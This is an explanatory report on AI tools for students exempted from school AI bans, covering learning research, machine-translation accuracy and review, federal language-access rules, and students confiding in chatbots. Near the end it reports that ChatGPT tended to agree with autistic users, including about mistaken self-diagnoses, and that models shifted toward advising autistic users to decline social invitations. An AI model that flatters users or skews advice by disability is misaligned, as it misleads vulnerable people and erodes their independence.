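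Larger studies of ordinary use have had similar results. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* (2026) describes a working paper that followed 26,811 secondary students in China for 30 months. AI raised their homework scores by 18% and cut their homework time by about a third, but their closed-book exam scores fell by 20%.

In the United States, Rismanchian and colleagues compared math problems that students could easily paste into a chatbot with graph problems they couldn't. Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) report in a Stanford research review that after ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the pasteable problems when unsupervised. On supervised tests, their odds of answering such problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. For students who had been getting 80% right, that would mean a drop to about 75%. Rismanchian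 told FutureEd, an education think tank, that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science.

But AI doesn't always reduce learning. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, which Walker and colleagues summarize, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic with AI or with traditional resources. The AI group knew more both immediately afterwards and a week later. Students who mainly had AI draft their essays wrote better ones while they had it, but the advantage disappeared when they wrote alone. Contractor and Reyes did not assign students to use AI in particular ways, so this is only weak evidence that the type of use matters.

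Hints aren't always better than answers, either. In another trial in the review, with 199 college students, those who immediately received the answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those whose chatbot started with encouragement and hints. What students have to do with the help may matter more. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave some of more than 6,000 Tennessee middle schoolers an AI math tutor that avoided giving answers. The tutor helped students recover from mistakes. A week later, it made a difference mainly for those who had been required to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. They scored about three percentage points higher on one practiced question than students under the same rule without AI, a difference that was only marginally significant.

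### Does the risk weaken or grow for an exempted student?

The case for restricting AI weakens when the tool only removes a barrier, as text-to-speech does for a sixth grader with dyslexia in science class. It stays the same if she asks a chatbot to write her book report, because dyslexia doesn't make writing practice less useful.

The risk probably grows when the tool takes over the skill the student finds hard. A student who struggles to read words needs more practice at it than her classmates do, and a boy who is learning English needs more practice in English. Paglialunga and Melogno (2025) raise this concern in *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Based Interventions for Students with Learning Disabilities* about students who "need to strengthen, not bypass, their cognitive functions".

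Exempted students may also use the tools far more than the Turkish students, who had six hours of AI-assisted practice over a semester. A student who runs every lesson through a translation app could pass that total in the first two days.

Some evidence suggests that weaker students get less from AI when they have to direct it themselves. In one trial in Walker and colleagues' review, 179 undergraduates, mostly in engineering, had either ChatGPT or other resources. Among those with ChatGPT, students who were better at prompting it and checking its answers learned more. A ten-year-old who can't yet read English fluently would struggle to do either in English. But in a trial with 770 Taiwanese high school students, software that chose each student's next programming problem raised unaided scores by 0.15 standard deviations compared with a fixed sequence, enough to move an average student from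 the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Beginners gained most. Both groups had the same AI tutor, so the trial measured only the effect of the sequencing.

None of these trials was about disabled students or newcomers to a language, so applying their results to exempted students is a reasonable guess at best.

### Evidence on students with disabilities

Very little research has tested whether AI helps or harms exempted students' learning. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched 818 papers and found 20 with strong causal evidence. They report that the research does not examine effects on students with IEPs or 504 plans, and that no causal study had yet examined support for English learners. Walker and colleagues' November update brought the total to 52 papers. None of the added papers focused on either group, and Walker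 and colleagues found little new evidence on whether AI narrows or widens educational gaps.

Reviews of research on disabled students have to rely on weaker studies. Paglialunga and Melogno found 11 studies on learning disabilities, mostly dyslexia, and all 11 reported positive results. The reviewers consider this statistically improbable and suspect that studies with disappointing results went unpublished. None of the studies followed students over an extended period.

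They also rated each study's *risk of bias*, meaning the risk that its design produced a misleading result. Their abstract gives 70% as moderate and 30% as high or serious, and the Educating All Learners Alliance repeats those figures. But 70% of 11 studies is 7.7 studies. The review's own table lists seven studies as moderate, three as high and one as serious:

7 ÷ 11 = 64%, 3 ÷ 11 = 27%, 1 ÷ 11 = 9%

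The reviewers made this mistake because two of the studies covered the same participants, so they counted 11 studies but divided by 10 experiments. As a result, the percentages in their text add up to 110%. Counting by experiment throughout puts 60% at moderate risk, 30% at high risk, 10% at serious risk and none at low risk, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the widely repeated figure suggests.

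The ratings apply to studies, but the Educating All Learners Alliance describes them as applying to "AI interventions", in a passage that also discusses algorithmic bias. This wording could also lead readers to think the ratings measure whether a tool is biased. A reading app could be fair or biased regardless of how well its study was designed.

One of the better experiments shows why the comparison matters. Samuelsson tested ways of practicing arithmetic with 1,006 eight-year-olds, 246 of whom had math difficulties. For those 246, an AI system had a very large effect of 1.63 standard deviations, which the review's abstract highlights, but memorization had a larger effect of 1.94. A school that read only the abstract could replace memorization with software that costs more and worked less well for these children.

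Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of intervention using artificial intelligence for students with disabilities*, pooled 16 studies and found an average effect of 1.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 90th percentile. Good human tutoring has an average effect of about 0.3, which would move the same student to about the 62nd. Weak study design is a more likely explanation for the gap than AI tools being four times as effective as a tutor. Four of the studies had no comparison group, and in nine the researchers delivered the program. Ten failed the What Works Clearinghouse standards, which American researchers use to judge education studies, and none met them without reservation. The only randomized trial tested glasses that help autistic children recognize emotions, which has little to do with schoolwork. Four of the 16 studies also appear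 in Paglialunga and Melogno's review, so the two reviews are not independent evidence.

The most useful large trial included many disabled students, though it wasn't designed for them. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied remedial math classes in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. They randomly assigned some grades to practice on Khan Academy, a learning website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which coaches students instead of giving answers. In the comparison grades, about 27% of students were in special education and about one in ten had dyslexia.

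Math scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as would be expected from Khan Academy practice without AI. The median student messaged the AI tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. The study found no clear differences between groups of students, but it could have detected only large ones, so it doesn't show whether disabled students gained more or less than the rest. It suggests that a tutor that waits for a typed question will help few students, and a child who struggles to write seems especially unlikely to ask.

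Older assistive technology has been tested better. In *Effects of Assistive Technology for Students with Reading and Writing Disabilities*, Svensson, Nordström and colleagues (2021) studied 149 students with severe reading difficulties. One group had 24 training sessions with tablet apps that read text aloud and take dictation, and the other had its usual support. Both groups' reading improved by similar amounts, as measured directly after the training and a year later. NCLD cites the study as evidence that such technology can increase motivation for schoolwork.

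The result is mildly reassuring about the sixth grader's app. If listening to text seriously damaged reading, the group with the apps should have fallen behind. But a study of this size could miss a small benefit or harm, and the apps did not summarize, explain or write anything.

### Evidence on English learners

The evidence is even thinner for the boy. The closest trials involved teenagers learning English as a foreign language. Walker and colleagues report that Meyer and colleagues gave 391 German students in grades 10 and 11 feedback on English essays from either GPT-4 or their teachers. The quality of the students' revisions and later writing did not differ significantly between the two groups. In an earlier German trial of 459 students, which Fesler and colleagues include, AI feedback led to more revision than no feedback.

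Both trials tested comments on a draft the student had written, which support the skill rather than replace it. The German students also had all their other lessons in a language they already spoke. The boy has to study science in the language he is still learning, and he may not understand feedback in English at all.

Park and colleagues' review includes a trial of 12 children aged 10 to 13 with mild intellectual disabilities, six of whom practiced English conversation with ChatGPT twice a week for 12 weeks. With six children in each group, one unusual child can change the result.

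Neither Stanford review lists a trial of translation, the main AI use that exemptions offer English learners. Such a trial could give newcomers full translation, translation that decreases over the year, or the school's usual help. All of them would later take a science test in their own language and an English test without the translation app. Until someone runs this trial, a district can't know how much translation is too much, and it should be suspicious of a supplier who claims to know.

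### Withholding support also harms learning

A school that takes text-to-speech away from exempted students until there is better evidence is also making an untested choice. NCLD points out that a device gives some students access to the curriculum itself, for example those with dysgraphia (a disability that makes writing very difficult). It also cites research in which text-to-speech helped students read faster and retain more.

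Suppose the school makes the sixth grader read the volcano chapter unaided for practice. The chapter is far above her comfortable reading level, so it is poor practice, and she learns little about volcanoes. By eighth grade she could be behind in science as well as in reading. Her reading may suffer too, because a text is easier to read when its subject is familiar. Without translation, the boy would fall behind even faster.

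This reply is strong for tools that remove barriers but weak for tools that replace skills, such as a chatbot that writes the sixth grader's book report. A school can therefore allow tools that remove barriers without waiting for a randomized trial, and ask for good evidence before it allows tools that replace skills.

The school also has to keep teaching the skill. The worst outcome for the sixth grader would be for the school to give her the app and then quietly cut her reading lessons because she is "managing". She needs text-to-speech in science and reading lessons without it.

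### Checking one student's learning

A student's teachers can't tell from the research how a tool will affect her, so they have to find out themselves. They need two measures, which they should take before she starts using the tool and every month or two afterwards.

The first test covers the subject, and she keeps text-to-speech for it because a science test without it would only measure her reading again. If she gets eight of ten questions right when she listens to the chapter and four when she reads it herself, the app is helping her learn the material.

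The other covers the skill that the app could replace, and she does it without the app. She reads a short, new passage aloud while the teacher counts the words she gets right in a minute. If her count keeps rising at least as fast as it did before she had the app, there is no sign of harm. If it stalls, the teacher should first check whether she has started using the app during reading practice and whether she still gets all her reading lessons. A stall alone wouldn't prove that the app was the cause.

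A bilingual adult can mark the boy's science answers in Spanish, and his language teacher can give him a short English passage to read without the app. If his science is good but his English isn't improving, he should keep using translation for new material and try more of the familiar material in English.

Teachers should ask both children what they think of the tools, but a student's opinion can't replace the measurements. Fesler and colleagues describe a trial with 344 English students aged 14 and 15. The students found a chatbot more helpful than taking notes, but they understood and remembered more of the text when they took notes.

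## Checking AI translation where mistakes can cause harm

The boy with the translation app mostly uses it for lessons, where a mistake usually leads to a wrong answer that his teacher can correct. But the same app can translate a letter about his medicine, a consent form or his mother's questions to the school nurse, where a mistake can do harm before anyone notices it. A district that exempts translation from its AI ban therefore has to decide which translations a person must check.

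### Why a fluent translation can be wrong

*Machine translation* is translation by software, including large language models, without a human translator. The software learns from huge numbers of existing texts which wording is likely to follow from a given sentence. This makes it good at producing sentences that read well, but a sentence can read well without matching the original. Some mistakes are especially risky:

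- If the software drops the word "not", an instruction means its opposite.
- Doses can change. The Spanish word *once* means eleven, so a label that leaves the English "once a day" untranslated could tell a Spanish speaker to take a medicine 11 times.
- Spanish often omits the subject of a sentence. If the boy writes *me pegó*, he may mean "he hit me" or "she hit me", and the software has to pick one.
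- Names of people and medicines can turn into ordinary words. A girl called Dolores can become "pains".
- Legal terms have meanings that a literal translation loses. In "free appropriate public education", "free" means that parents don't pay. Spanish has a different word for "free" in the sense of "unrestricted".

Often neither the sender nor the recipient of an AI translation can spot a mistake in it. For example, when a nurse who can't read Spanish sends a translated letter to a mother who can't read English, each of them has a version that seems fine.

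Absurd mistakes are less dangerous than plausible ones because the reader can tell that something is wrong. Omissions may be the hardest to notice. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a child's plan for days when the child feels unwell. The English version included an instruction to take rescue medication. The translation kept "I do not feel good" and left out the rest. A parent reading it would have no reason to suspect that a line was missing.

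Quality also varies a lot by language. Software has far more Spanish text to learn from than Somali, and languages whose grammar differs greatly from English, such as Chinese, are harder to translate into. Suppliers may also put less work into smaller languages. The hospital in Martos and colleagues' study tried to improve its software with professionally translated documents. It had 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese, but the supplier hadn't enabled this option for Somali.

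### Two cases outside medicine

In 2017, a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver whether he could search the car. The app produced *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" The trooper searched it and found drugs. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a federal judge excluded the evidence because the government hadn't shown that the driver understood what he was agreeing to.

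The news site Rest of World reported in 2023 on a Pashto-speaking refugee from Afghanistan whose asylum claim a US court had denied. In her interviews, she said she had gone through one event alone, but her written statement seemed to describe other people with her because a translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

In both cases, someone who knew both languages found the mistake by checking the original words. Few parents who sign a mistranslated IEP will have anyone to do that, so mistakes in special education documents could easily go unreported.

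### What hospitals have found

The best evidence comes from *discharge instructions*, the notes that tell patients how to look after themselves when they leave a hospital. Like the letters a school sends home about a child's health, they are short, practical and often written in a hurry.

#### Early studies of Google Translate

Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, had professional translators check the software's translations of real instructions sentence by sentence. Google Translate mistranslated 8% of sentences into Spanish and 19% into Chinese. Potentially harmful mistakes appeared in 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones. Khoong and colleagues concluded that such translations could supplement the written English, with a warning about possible errors, but not replace it.

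*A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) tested Google's translations of 20 common phrases into seven languages. Twenty bilingual volunteers explained in English what each translation meant, and the researchers judged whether the original meaning had survived. The meaning survived in 94% of cases for Spanish, 90% for Tagalog, 82.5% for Korean, 81.7% for Chinese, 77.5% for Vietnamese, 67.5% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian. These figures are rough because some languages had only two volunteers. The true Armenian figure could plausibly be between 38% and 71%.

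In an Armenian translation of advice to take ibuprofen for pain, "ibuprofen" became "anti-tank missile." In a Chinese translation, the blood thinner Coumadin became "soybeans," so the patient would have read an instruction to stop eating soybeans and might have kept taking the drug.

Layout also caused problems. Farsi runs from right to left, but the researchers' first Farsi worksheet came out left to right, and the volunteer couldn't read it. Someone who doesn't know Farsi might have given it to a patient without noticing the error.

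#### Newer studies

Martos and colleagues compared software and professional translations of 34 real discharge instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital. They used a *neural machine translation* system, built only to translate, because the hospital worried that a general language model might invent things. They split the documents into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Translators who didn't know which version came from software scored both. The table shows the share with at least one mistake that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

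| Language | Sections: software | Sections: professional | Whole documents: software | Whole documents: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the software did about as well as the professionals on individual sections. It made serious mistakes in eight documents, compared with four for the professionals, but with only 34 documents that difference could be chance. In Somali, hardly any section was safe to use.

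More than half of the professionals' Chinese documents contained a mistake that mattered, so a school that pays for a human translation shouldn't assume it is flawless. Martos and colleagues used an outside translation company to represent normal practice.

Language models have done better in Spanish. Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate 100 real discharge instructions. Two doctors and two medical interpreters scored the translations. They flagged one document because a reviewer objected to the phrase *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion". The team later accepted the phrase as one of several correct terms. They suggested that future prompts could include the patient's nationality or dialect.

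That is an excellent result, but it isn't directly comparable with the Seattle one. The Seattle graders found serious mistakes even in professional Spanish translations. Carreras Tartak and colleagues had no professional translations to score alongside the model's, so we can't tell whether their reviewers were more lenient or the model was much better.

For other languages, there is much less evidence on language models. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools from September 2024, each of which translated four short texts into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate each made potentially harmful mistakes in two of the four Albanian texts and one of the four Portuguese texts. ChatGPT-4 made none in any language, but it translated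 only 12 texts. A tool that makes a harmful mistake in one text out of five would still have about a 7% chance of translating 12 texts without one.

None of the tools made a harmful mistake in Vietnamese, but the Seattle software made serious mistakes in 41% of its Vietnamese sections. The two studies used different texts, tools and graders, and Wu and colleagues had only one translator per language. A single published figure for Vietnamese is therefore a poor guide to how well a given product will translate a given school's letters.

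All of these tools are now old, and studies of the newest models on this task are hard to find, especially for less common languages. A district shouldn't assume that the Somali figures still hold, or that a model with excellent Spanish now has good Somali.

### How small error rates add up

An error rate of 2% per sentence sounds low, but a document has many sentences. If each sentence has the same chance *p* of containing a potentially harmful mistake, and mistakes occur independently of each other, the chance of at least one in a document of *n* sentences is:

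1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 40-sentence document, the rates that Khoong and colleagues found for Spanish and Chinese give:

Spanish: 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

Chinese: 1 − 0.92⁴⁰ ≈ 96%

In reality, mistakes aren't independent. If the software gets the name of a medicine wrong, it may do so in every sentence that mentions it. When mistakes cluster like this, more documents have none, so the formula overstates the chance that a document contains a mistake.

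The Seattle study reported serious mistakes for both sections and whole documents, so we can check how much the independence assumption exaggerates the risk. Its 34 documents had 148 sections, an average of 4.35 each. For the software's Vietnamese translations, the formula predicts that 90% of documents would contain a serious mistake, and 82% did. For Spanish, it predicts 26%, and the real figure was 24%. Part of the gap arises because the documents varied in length, while the formula treats them all as average. The assumption therefore exaggerates the risk somewhat, but not enough to change the conclusion for a long document.

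The same sum with the Seattle rates needs one more assumption, because they are for sections and not sentences. At 15 words a sentence, a 40-sentence document has 600 words, or about 11 sections of 55 words:

Spanish, software: 1 − 0.932¹¹ ≈ 54%

Vietnamese, software: 1 − 0.595¹¹ ≈ 99.7%

Vietnamese, professional: 1 − 0.865¹¹ ≈ 80%

Spanish translation may have improved since 2019 even though the result is almost the same, because Martos and colleagues also counted mistakes that would only delay care, which is a broader standard than potential harm.

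Carreras Tartak and colleagues scored Claude Sonnet 3.5's translations as whole documents and found none of the 100 unacceptable. The true rate of unacceptable translations could still be as high as about 3% for documents of similar length, judged by the same reviewers' standards. If a district sent out 2,000 such letters a year, up to about 60 could contain a serious mistake.

These results range from under 3% to nearly 100%, so a district needs figures for its own tool and languages. A supplier's average across all languages would hide the figures that matter most.

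### The health-care rule

Health care has a specific federal rule on machine translation. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in certain health programs, including those that receive money from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Under eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the government's continuously updated online version of the regulation (45 CFR 92.201), a qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any of these is true:

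- the text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of a person with limited English;
- accuracy is essential;
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A letter may need review because it is full of technical terms, even if little is at stake.

The regulation doesn't specify whether the review must come before the patient sees the text. In December 2024, HHS sent providers a letter about the rule, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (HHS Office for Civil Rights, 2024). According to a summary by the law firm McDermott, *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, providers should have critical documents reviewed "as soon as practicable". This leaves room to hand over an unreviewed translation in an emergency and correct it afterwards, but the correction may come too late if the mistake is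 in a dose the patient takes that night.

According to the summary, an employee doesn't meet the translation requirements just by identifying as proficient in a language. A receptionist who grew up speaking Spanish may be an excellent translator, but the hospital has to establish that first.

For spoken language, a separate requirement is that providers offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs one. They may not rely on a child to interpret, except temporarily in an emergency while they find someone qualified. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*, a legal analysis, concludes that the framework neither clearly includes nor excludes AI interpreting. A qualified interpreter must have demonstrated language skills and follow professional ethics, and it is hard to see how software could meet the second condition.

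The translation rule was still in force as of July 20, 2026, according to the eCFR. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the same set of regulations, but those parts don't affect translation. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* explains that they concerned gender identity.

The rule generally doesn't apply to a classroom, but it may cover a health clinic inside a school if the clinic receives HHS money. The boy's asthma plan could therefore need human review if the clinic translates it but not if his teacher does, even though his parents need it to be right in either case. A district can avoid this inconsistency by adopting the health-care standard for all its important documents.

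### The federal push for AI translation

The rest of the federal government has moved toward translating less and using AI more for what it still translates. On March 1, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 order that told agencies to improve access for people with limited English.

The Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), a July 14 memo from the Attorney General, tells federal agencies how to carry out the order. It encourages them to consider offering some services only in English and making "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" to save money. If a service in another language is "mission critical", the agency should translate the information accurately and add a note that the English version is authoritative.

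The memo doesn't define responsible use or mention human review. The note that the English version is correct if the two versions differ is also little help to someone who can't read English.

The memo doesn't cancel the health-care rule. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out that the order and memo apply only to federal agencies. They don't change the duties of organizations that receive federal money, which include nearly all hospitals and every public school district. In *Federal Push for English-Only Services Worries Educators, Advocates* (Najarro, 2025), experts on English learners likewise saw no immediate effect on schools but worried about the longer term.

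These organizations have lost much of the advice on how to meet their duties. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* records that in April 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its main guidance on limited English proficiency. That July, the department also suspended LEP.gov, the government's language access website, according to its notice *Limited English Proficiency* (2025). Dynamic Language's *DHS rescinded its Title VI language access guidance* reports that the Department of Homeland Security withdrew its own guidance in 2026.

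A footnote in the memo confirms that agencies must still provide effective communication under disability law, so the memo changes nothing for the girl who speaks through her tablet. But the boy's family may find fewer federal forms in Spanish, and those forms may be machine-translated.

The Justice Department had promised new guidance by January 2026, within 180 days, but didn't publish it until November. Political Wire's *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only* (2026) quotes its main instruction, that agencies "should strive to operate solely in English". The department could still change the guidance, since the public can comment until January 11, 2027 (Williams, *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language*, 2026).

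By contrast, the Language Access for All Act would create a legal right to language services from federal agencies. Slator's *New Federal Language Access Bill Proposed in US House of Representatives* describes the bill, which Representative Grace Meng introduced in January 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

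### When the alternative is no translation

The comparison so far has been between software and a professional translator, but often no professional is available. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Martos and colleagues report that professional translation sometimes takes 90 to 120 minutes but more commonly several days. A family leaving the emergency room can't wait days to learn which symptoms mean they should come back.

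For a Spanish-speaking family, a translation by a good language model is clearly better than a page of English. Even if 3% of the model's translations contained a serious mistake, the other 97% would give families information they wouldn't otherwise have. It would be unreasonable to withhold all of them for the sake of safety.

A strict rule can also push staff toward less safe tools. Carreras Tartak and colleagues note that clinicians who want a translation often turn informally to tools such as Google Translate, which their hospital generally hasn't approved and can't audit. A teacher who has to wait a week for the translation office will likewise paste the letter into whatever app is on her phone. A district that approves one good tool can at least test it, protect the family's data and keep a copy of what was sent.

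The argument is much weaker for a language the tool translates badly. A Somali-speaking mother who gets a page of English knows she can't read it and can look for help, but if she gets a page of fluent Somali that is wrong about her son's feeding tube, she may follow it. The software Martos and colleagues tested made mistakes in nine sections out of ten, so it could easily have done more harm than good.

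The alternative to machine translation is also sometimes an interpreter, rather than no translation at all. Taira and colleagues point out that most American hospitals can reach an interpreter by phone, even when they can't get anything translated in writing. They recommend giving the patient the English instructions and having the interpreter explain them aloud. The patient then repeats the instructions in her own words, so that the interpreter can catch misunderstandings. A school can do the same in a ten-minute call. But the mother then has nothing in Spanish to check later, when she can't remember whether it was one spoonful or two. In an emergency, it is probably best to have an interpreter go through the important parts and to give her a machine translation to take home.

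### Sorting texts before anyone translates them

A district can't afford to have a professional check every worksheet, and it doesn't need to. It can sort what it translates into three groups:

| Treatment | Examples | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Lunch menus, event notices, ordinary worksheets | A mistake does little damage, and someone will probably correct it |
| Software, then a qualified translator | Medicine and allergy plans, IEPs and 504 plans, consent forms, suspension letters, laboratory safety rules | A mistake could affect health, safety or legal rights |
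| A human interpreter | IEP meetings, disciplinary hearings, a child's report of abuse, a parent's conversation with the nurse | People need to ask questions, and their exact words may matter later |

The person who sends the text can place it in a group with a few questions.

1. **Is it a conversation?** If people have to agree to something, explain what happened or discuss a child's health, they need an interpreter. Small talk and directions to the gym don't. Software can also fail in both directions. *Language Translation Apps in Health Care Settings* describes a simulated talk between an anesthetist and a Mandarin-speaking patient in which Google Translate was 72% accurate into Mandarin and 67% accurate back into English.
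2. **What happens if a sentence is wrong and nobody notices?** If the answer involves injury, money, a legal right or a deadline, a qualified translator should review the text. One sentence is enough. A cheerful letter about a field trip needs review if it also asks parents to list allergies.
3. **Has anyone tested this tool in this language?** If not, the district should use it alone only for texts where a mistake would be trivial. An ordinary worksheet is fine in Spanish. In a language where the tool often fails, a worksheet could teach the student things that are false.
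4. **Can it wait?** If not, the school sends the machine translation together with the English original and a phone number for an interpreter. A note in the family's own language should explain that nobody has checked the translation yet. A translator then reviews it as soon as possible, and the school phones the family if anything important was wrong.

For the third question, a district can run the English versions of about 20 professionally translated letters through the tool. A qualified translator then scores both translations of each letter without knowing which is which. The Seattle hospital chose its system after comparing two documents per language, too few to detect any but the most frequent mistakes. Giving the tool the district's own documents may not improve its translations. In Seattle, this helped in only one of the three languages where the hospital could try it.

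#### Making the review smaller

Reviewing takes less time if the district avoids translating the same text twice. Of the 34 instructions in the Seattle study, 27 came entirely from templates, and school letters are probably similar. A professional can translate the standard parts of a medicine plan once, and after that a reviewer needs to check only the child's name, the dose and whatever else the school adds. Reading the finished page is still worthwhile, because inserting the wrong number can make a correct sentence wrong.

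Plain English may also help. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material* (Chen, Acosta and Barry, 2016) found that the software translated simple sentences such as "Stop smoking" perfectly but made more mistakes in sentences at a higher reading level. Wu and colleagues found no such effect, though they tested only four texts, all between sixth- and ninth-grade level. Clear writing is still worth the effort because it is easier for both the reviewer and the parent. Staff should also spell out abbreviations, because the tools Wu and colleagues tested made dangerous errors in translating them.

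The reviewer needs the original and the translation side by side. Someone reading only the translation would notice awkward phrases but miss the line omitted from the asthma plan. The reviewer can sensibly check first that every sentence is there, then the numbers, dates, names and negatives, and finally the style. For the few documents where a mistake could be fatal, such as a plan for a severe allergy, a second translator should check too. Chen, Acosta and Barry found that one sentence translated by a professional human translator could also have had a bad effect on patients.

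#### Why translating it back isn't enough

Staff who don't know the language often try *back-translation*. They use the software to translate the Spanish version back into English, then compare the result with their original letter. This takes a minute and catches some obvious errors, such as "ibuprofen" coming back as "anti-tank missile".

Translating back can also miss serious errors. The trooper in Kansas could have translated *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* back into English and got "Can I search the car?", because *buscar* can mean "search", as in "search for". The result would have matched what he meant to say, even though he had asked the driver the wrong question. If the same model translates in both directions, it may also make matching mistakes that cancel out. Using a different product to translate back reduces this risk, but two products can make the same mistake.

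A back-translation can also raise a false alarm, as when *conmoción cerebral*, a normal way to say "concussion", is translated literally into English. It can't show that the Farsi text runs in the wrong direction, or that the Spanish is too formal for the boy's mother to follow.

A teacher can reasonably use back-translation to check a notice about picture day, where it may catch an embarrassing mistake. A bad back-translation is a reason to hold a medicine plan, but a qualified translator still needs to read the plan even when the back-translation is good.

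## Protecting exempted users in open-ended chatbot conversations

A school can approve a general-purpose chatbot for one task, but the chatbot will also reply to almost anything else a student types. Suppose a tenth grader with an intellectual disability uses one to simplify her history reading. She pastes in four pages on the Great Depression and gets one page that she can follow. Then she types that she feels depressed and that nobody sits with her at lunch. The chatbot replies to that as well, so the school, which meant to provide a reading aid, has also given her a source of advice about loneliness.

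*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, notes that students may confide in a responsive chatbot even if a school introduced it only as a support tool. A chatbot could simplify every chapter perfectly and still respond badly to the message about lunch, so the school has to check for that separately.

### How many students confide in chatbots?

The disputed 73% figure comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology's 2025 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports that 73% of students with an IEP or 504 plan had held back-and-forth conversations with AI, compared with 63% of students without one, so Education International described the figure correctly. The definition covers any exchange in which a student types something to an AI system and gets a response,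 at school or elsewhere, including asking for help with algebra or describing a breakup. The comparison therefore doesn't show that disabled students use AI more than other students for schoolwork or for company.

The difference in frequency is larger. Half of the students with a plan had these conversations at least once a week, compared with 30% of the others. With 394 students in one group and 632 in the other, sampling error alone means the true gap could be anywhere from about 14 to 26 percentage points for weekly use, and from 4 to 16 points for any use.

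The survey's figures on emotional use are easy to misread because they include use by friends. Of the students surveyed, 42% said that "they or a friend" had used AI for mental health support in the past school year. The figure was also 42% for using it as a friend or companion, and 19% for a romantic relationship. One student in a romantic relationship with a chatbot could lead several classmates to answer yes. GovTech's *CDT* (2025) incorrectly reported the mental health and romance figures as students' own use. Surveys that ask only about a teenager's own use get much lower numbers. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center figure of 12% for emotional support or advice.

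Laird and colleagues don't break down emotional use by disability, but a British survey, Internet Matters' *Me, myself and AI* (2025), comes closer. It surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 and classed 188 as vulnerable because they had special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help. Among these children, 17% had used Character.AI, a companion service, compared with 6% of the rest. Of the vulnerable children who used chatbots, 23% said they did so because they had no one else to speak to, compared with 12% of all child users. The 23% figure is imprecise because it represents only about 30 children.

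Schools can enable personal conversations with AI without intending to. Laird and colleagues found that 31% of students who talk to AI for personal reasons do so through a device, tool or software from their school, which could be an approved chatbot or just a laptop. Only 11% of teachers said their training covered what to do if a student's AI use seemed to be harming the student.

Adults may not hear about it from the student either. In RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 63% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice said they had told nobody.

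### Benefits and harms for autistic users

Much of the recent research on autistic people and chatbots involves adults, so it is only a rough guide to teenagers. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analyzed 3,984 social media posts about autistic users' experiences with ChatGPT. Some benefits were substantial. One person typed "at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help" and reported that it worked. Others used ChatGPT to start tasks they felt unable to begin, or to work out what an ambiguous message meant. Several valued being able to write bluntly without offending anyone, and one used it to avoid overburdening loved ones.

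The same posts also describe harms. ChatGPT tended to agree with users, including about mistaken self-diagnoses. One user came to rely on it for every email and felt that "computer algorithms" were dealing with people in their place. People who post about ChatGPT aren't typical of autistic people, and the study doesn't measure how common any of this is. It does show that the same habit can both help and harm. A student may learn something by checking the tone of a difficult message, but has lost some independence if they can't send any message without checking it.

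Telling a chatbot about a diagnosis can also change its advice. For *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) put everyday dilemmas to six models, with and without a statement that the user was autistic, and collected 345,000 responses. In one dilemma, a tired user asked whether to join coworkers for drinks or go home. Across the models, mentioning autism made advice to decline social invitations about 2.4 times as likely. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate rose from 15.5% to 74.4%.

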